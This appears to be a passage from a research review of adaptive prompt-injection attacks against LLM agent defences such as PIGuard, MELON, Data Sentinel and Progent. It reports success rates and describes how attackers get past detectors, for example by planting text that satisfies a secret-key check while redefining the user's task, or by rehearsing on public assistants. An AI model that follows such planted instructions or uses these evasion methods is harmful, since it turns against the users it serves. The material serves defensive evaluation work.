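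| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks | Revised attacks | Median tries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 0% | 55.7% | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 0% | 41.0% | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign | 1.6% | 24.6% | 42 |
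| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 9.8% | 4.5 |

The medians cover only the cases where the attacker succeeded. Against AttriGuard on Gemini, the attacker succeeded quickly in four cases and never in the other 57. Raising the limit to 500 tries increased the success rate against MELON to 90.2% but didn't change it against AttriGuard. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard tried to get the agent to visit a particular website. That could pass for a sensible step in the user's task, and random tool names wouldn't have made it look less sensible.

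Three of these studies tested Meta SecAlign, and the strongest search in each succeeded 96%, 24.6% and 12.5% of the time. The cases and at least some of the models differed between studies, but the attackers also differed greatly in strength, so a low success rate may mean that the search was weak.

### Defences that hide something

Two of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* depended on something the attacker wasn't supposed to know. One of them, Data Sentinel, gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the outside text. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text, so the program rejects the text.

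An attacker who doesn't know the key can succeed with planted text that lets the detector repeat the key and then changes what the main model does. The automated attacker found texts that redefined the user's task without openly replacing it, and these got past the detector in every case. A longer key, or a new one for each request, probably wouldn't have helped, because the detector has the key and supplies it. The attack is a version of the deputy attack on randomised programs.

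The MELON defence runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search, which revises its attack text, succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about MELON. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, it found texts that made the agent act differently in the two runs and succeeded 95% of the time. Revision alone was therefore enough for most of the success.

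That gain doesn't apply to nonces, because reading a program's code doesn't reveal the next nonce. MELON's request, by contrast, is part of its published design, so anyone who reads the code learns it.

Extra knowledge can also make a search less successful. When Ma and colleagues gave their search the reason for each failure and the PIGuard filter's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the language model focused on passing the filter and wrote texts that were less effective at directing the agent.

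The other defences in these studies were fixed prompts and delimiters, filters, trained models, permission rules and systems that track where data came from. The 95% success against spotlighting doesn't measure how well fresh markers work, and it is even weaker evidence about random element references. Comparing a permanent marker with a fresh one, as suggested earlier for a fixed attack, would also be worthwhile with an attacker who revises the text.

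### Checks outside the model

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that use ordinary code outside the model to decide which actions to allow. It argues that developers have tested these defences mostly with fixed attacks, the same way they once tested filters and trained models that later failed.

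Researchers tried a defence-aware attack on Progent, the system of permission rules. A language model updates those rules as the agent works, so the planted text presented a harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved. The researchers wrote this text by hand and didn't revise it in response to results. They ran the experiment three times with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model.

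| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The defence-aware attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to the defence. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty's team works for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle.

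Ma and colleagues tested an iterative attacker. Its search did not increase attack success against Progent or CaMeL on GPT-4o mini, but more than doubled it against DRIFT, which uses a language model at each step to judge whether an action fits the plan. This is consistent with the view that searches work best where a model makes the decision. Neither study tested an attacker with both full knowledge of the defence and hundreds of tries.

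Random element references also rely on an exact check by ordinary code, but that check only confirms that a button exists, not that the user wanted the agent to press it. Progent's resistance to these attacks is therefore not evidence that random references would stop them.

The user's request can weaken a defence too. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside content. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 31.1% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 54.2% when the user left the action itself open. The last group had only 24 cases, but its higher rate makes sense. If the user asks the assistant to do everything on a shared to-do list, a planted item looks like any other. Even if a nonce correctly marked the whole list as outside text, the user would still have told the assistant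 to follow it.

### Few tries and little feedback

Many real attackers have none of the advantages of the attackers in these experiments. He et al. describe a "realistic" attacker who doesn't know the defence or the user's request, can't see what the agent does, and has to write one text that works for many victims. They also tested a fully informed attacker as a stress test, but consider such an attacker unlikely in practice.

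Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can make many tries. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attack success was 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The shortfall suggests that in some cases the attacker fails however often they try. But limiting attackers to one try would still stop most of the attacks that succeed within a hundred.

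Limiting attackers to one try is difficult, though. Someone who emails planted instructions to thousands of people gets thousands of tries, and may also get some feedback. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who diverts payments can count the ones that arrive. Even a 1% success rate would produce 1,000 victims from 100,000 emails.

None of these five studies measured how many attempts real attackers make or how much they learn from each one. He and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email to extract sensitive information without the user clicking anything. The case shows that a widely used product can be vulnerable to a single message, but not how many attempts it takes to find a message that works.

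Attackers can also rehearse on their own copy of a publicly available assistant, trying hundreds of texts with full feedback and sending out only the best one. Each victim then receives only one attempt, so a per-account limit on tries is never reached. Rehearsal doesn't reveal the nonces that the victims' assistants generate, but a text that worked whatever the nonce was could work on the victims too. A company's in-house assistant is harder to rehearse against, but an attacker may not need many tries. Half of the successful attacks on PIGuard with Gemini took fewer than five.
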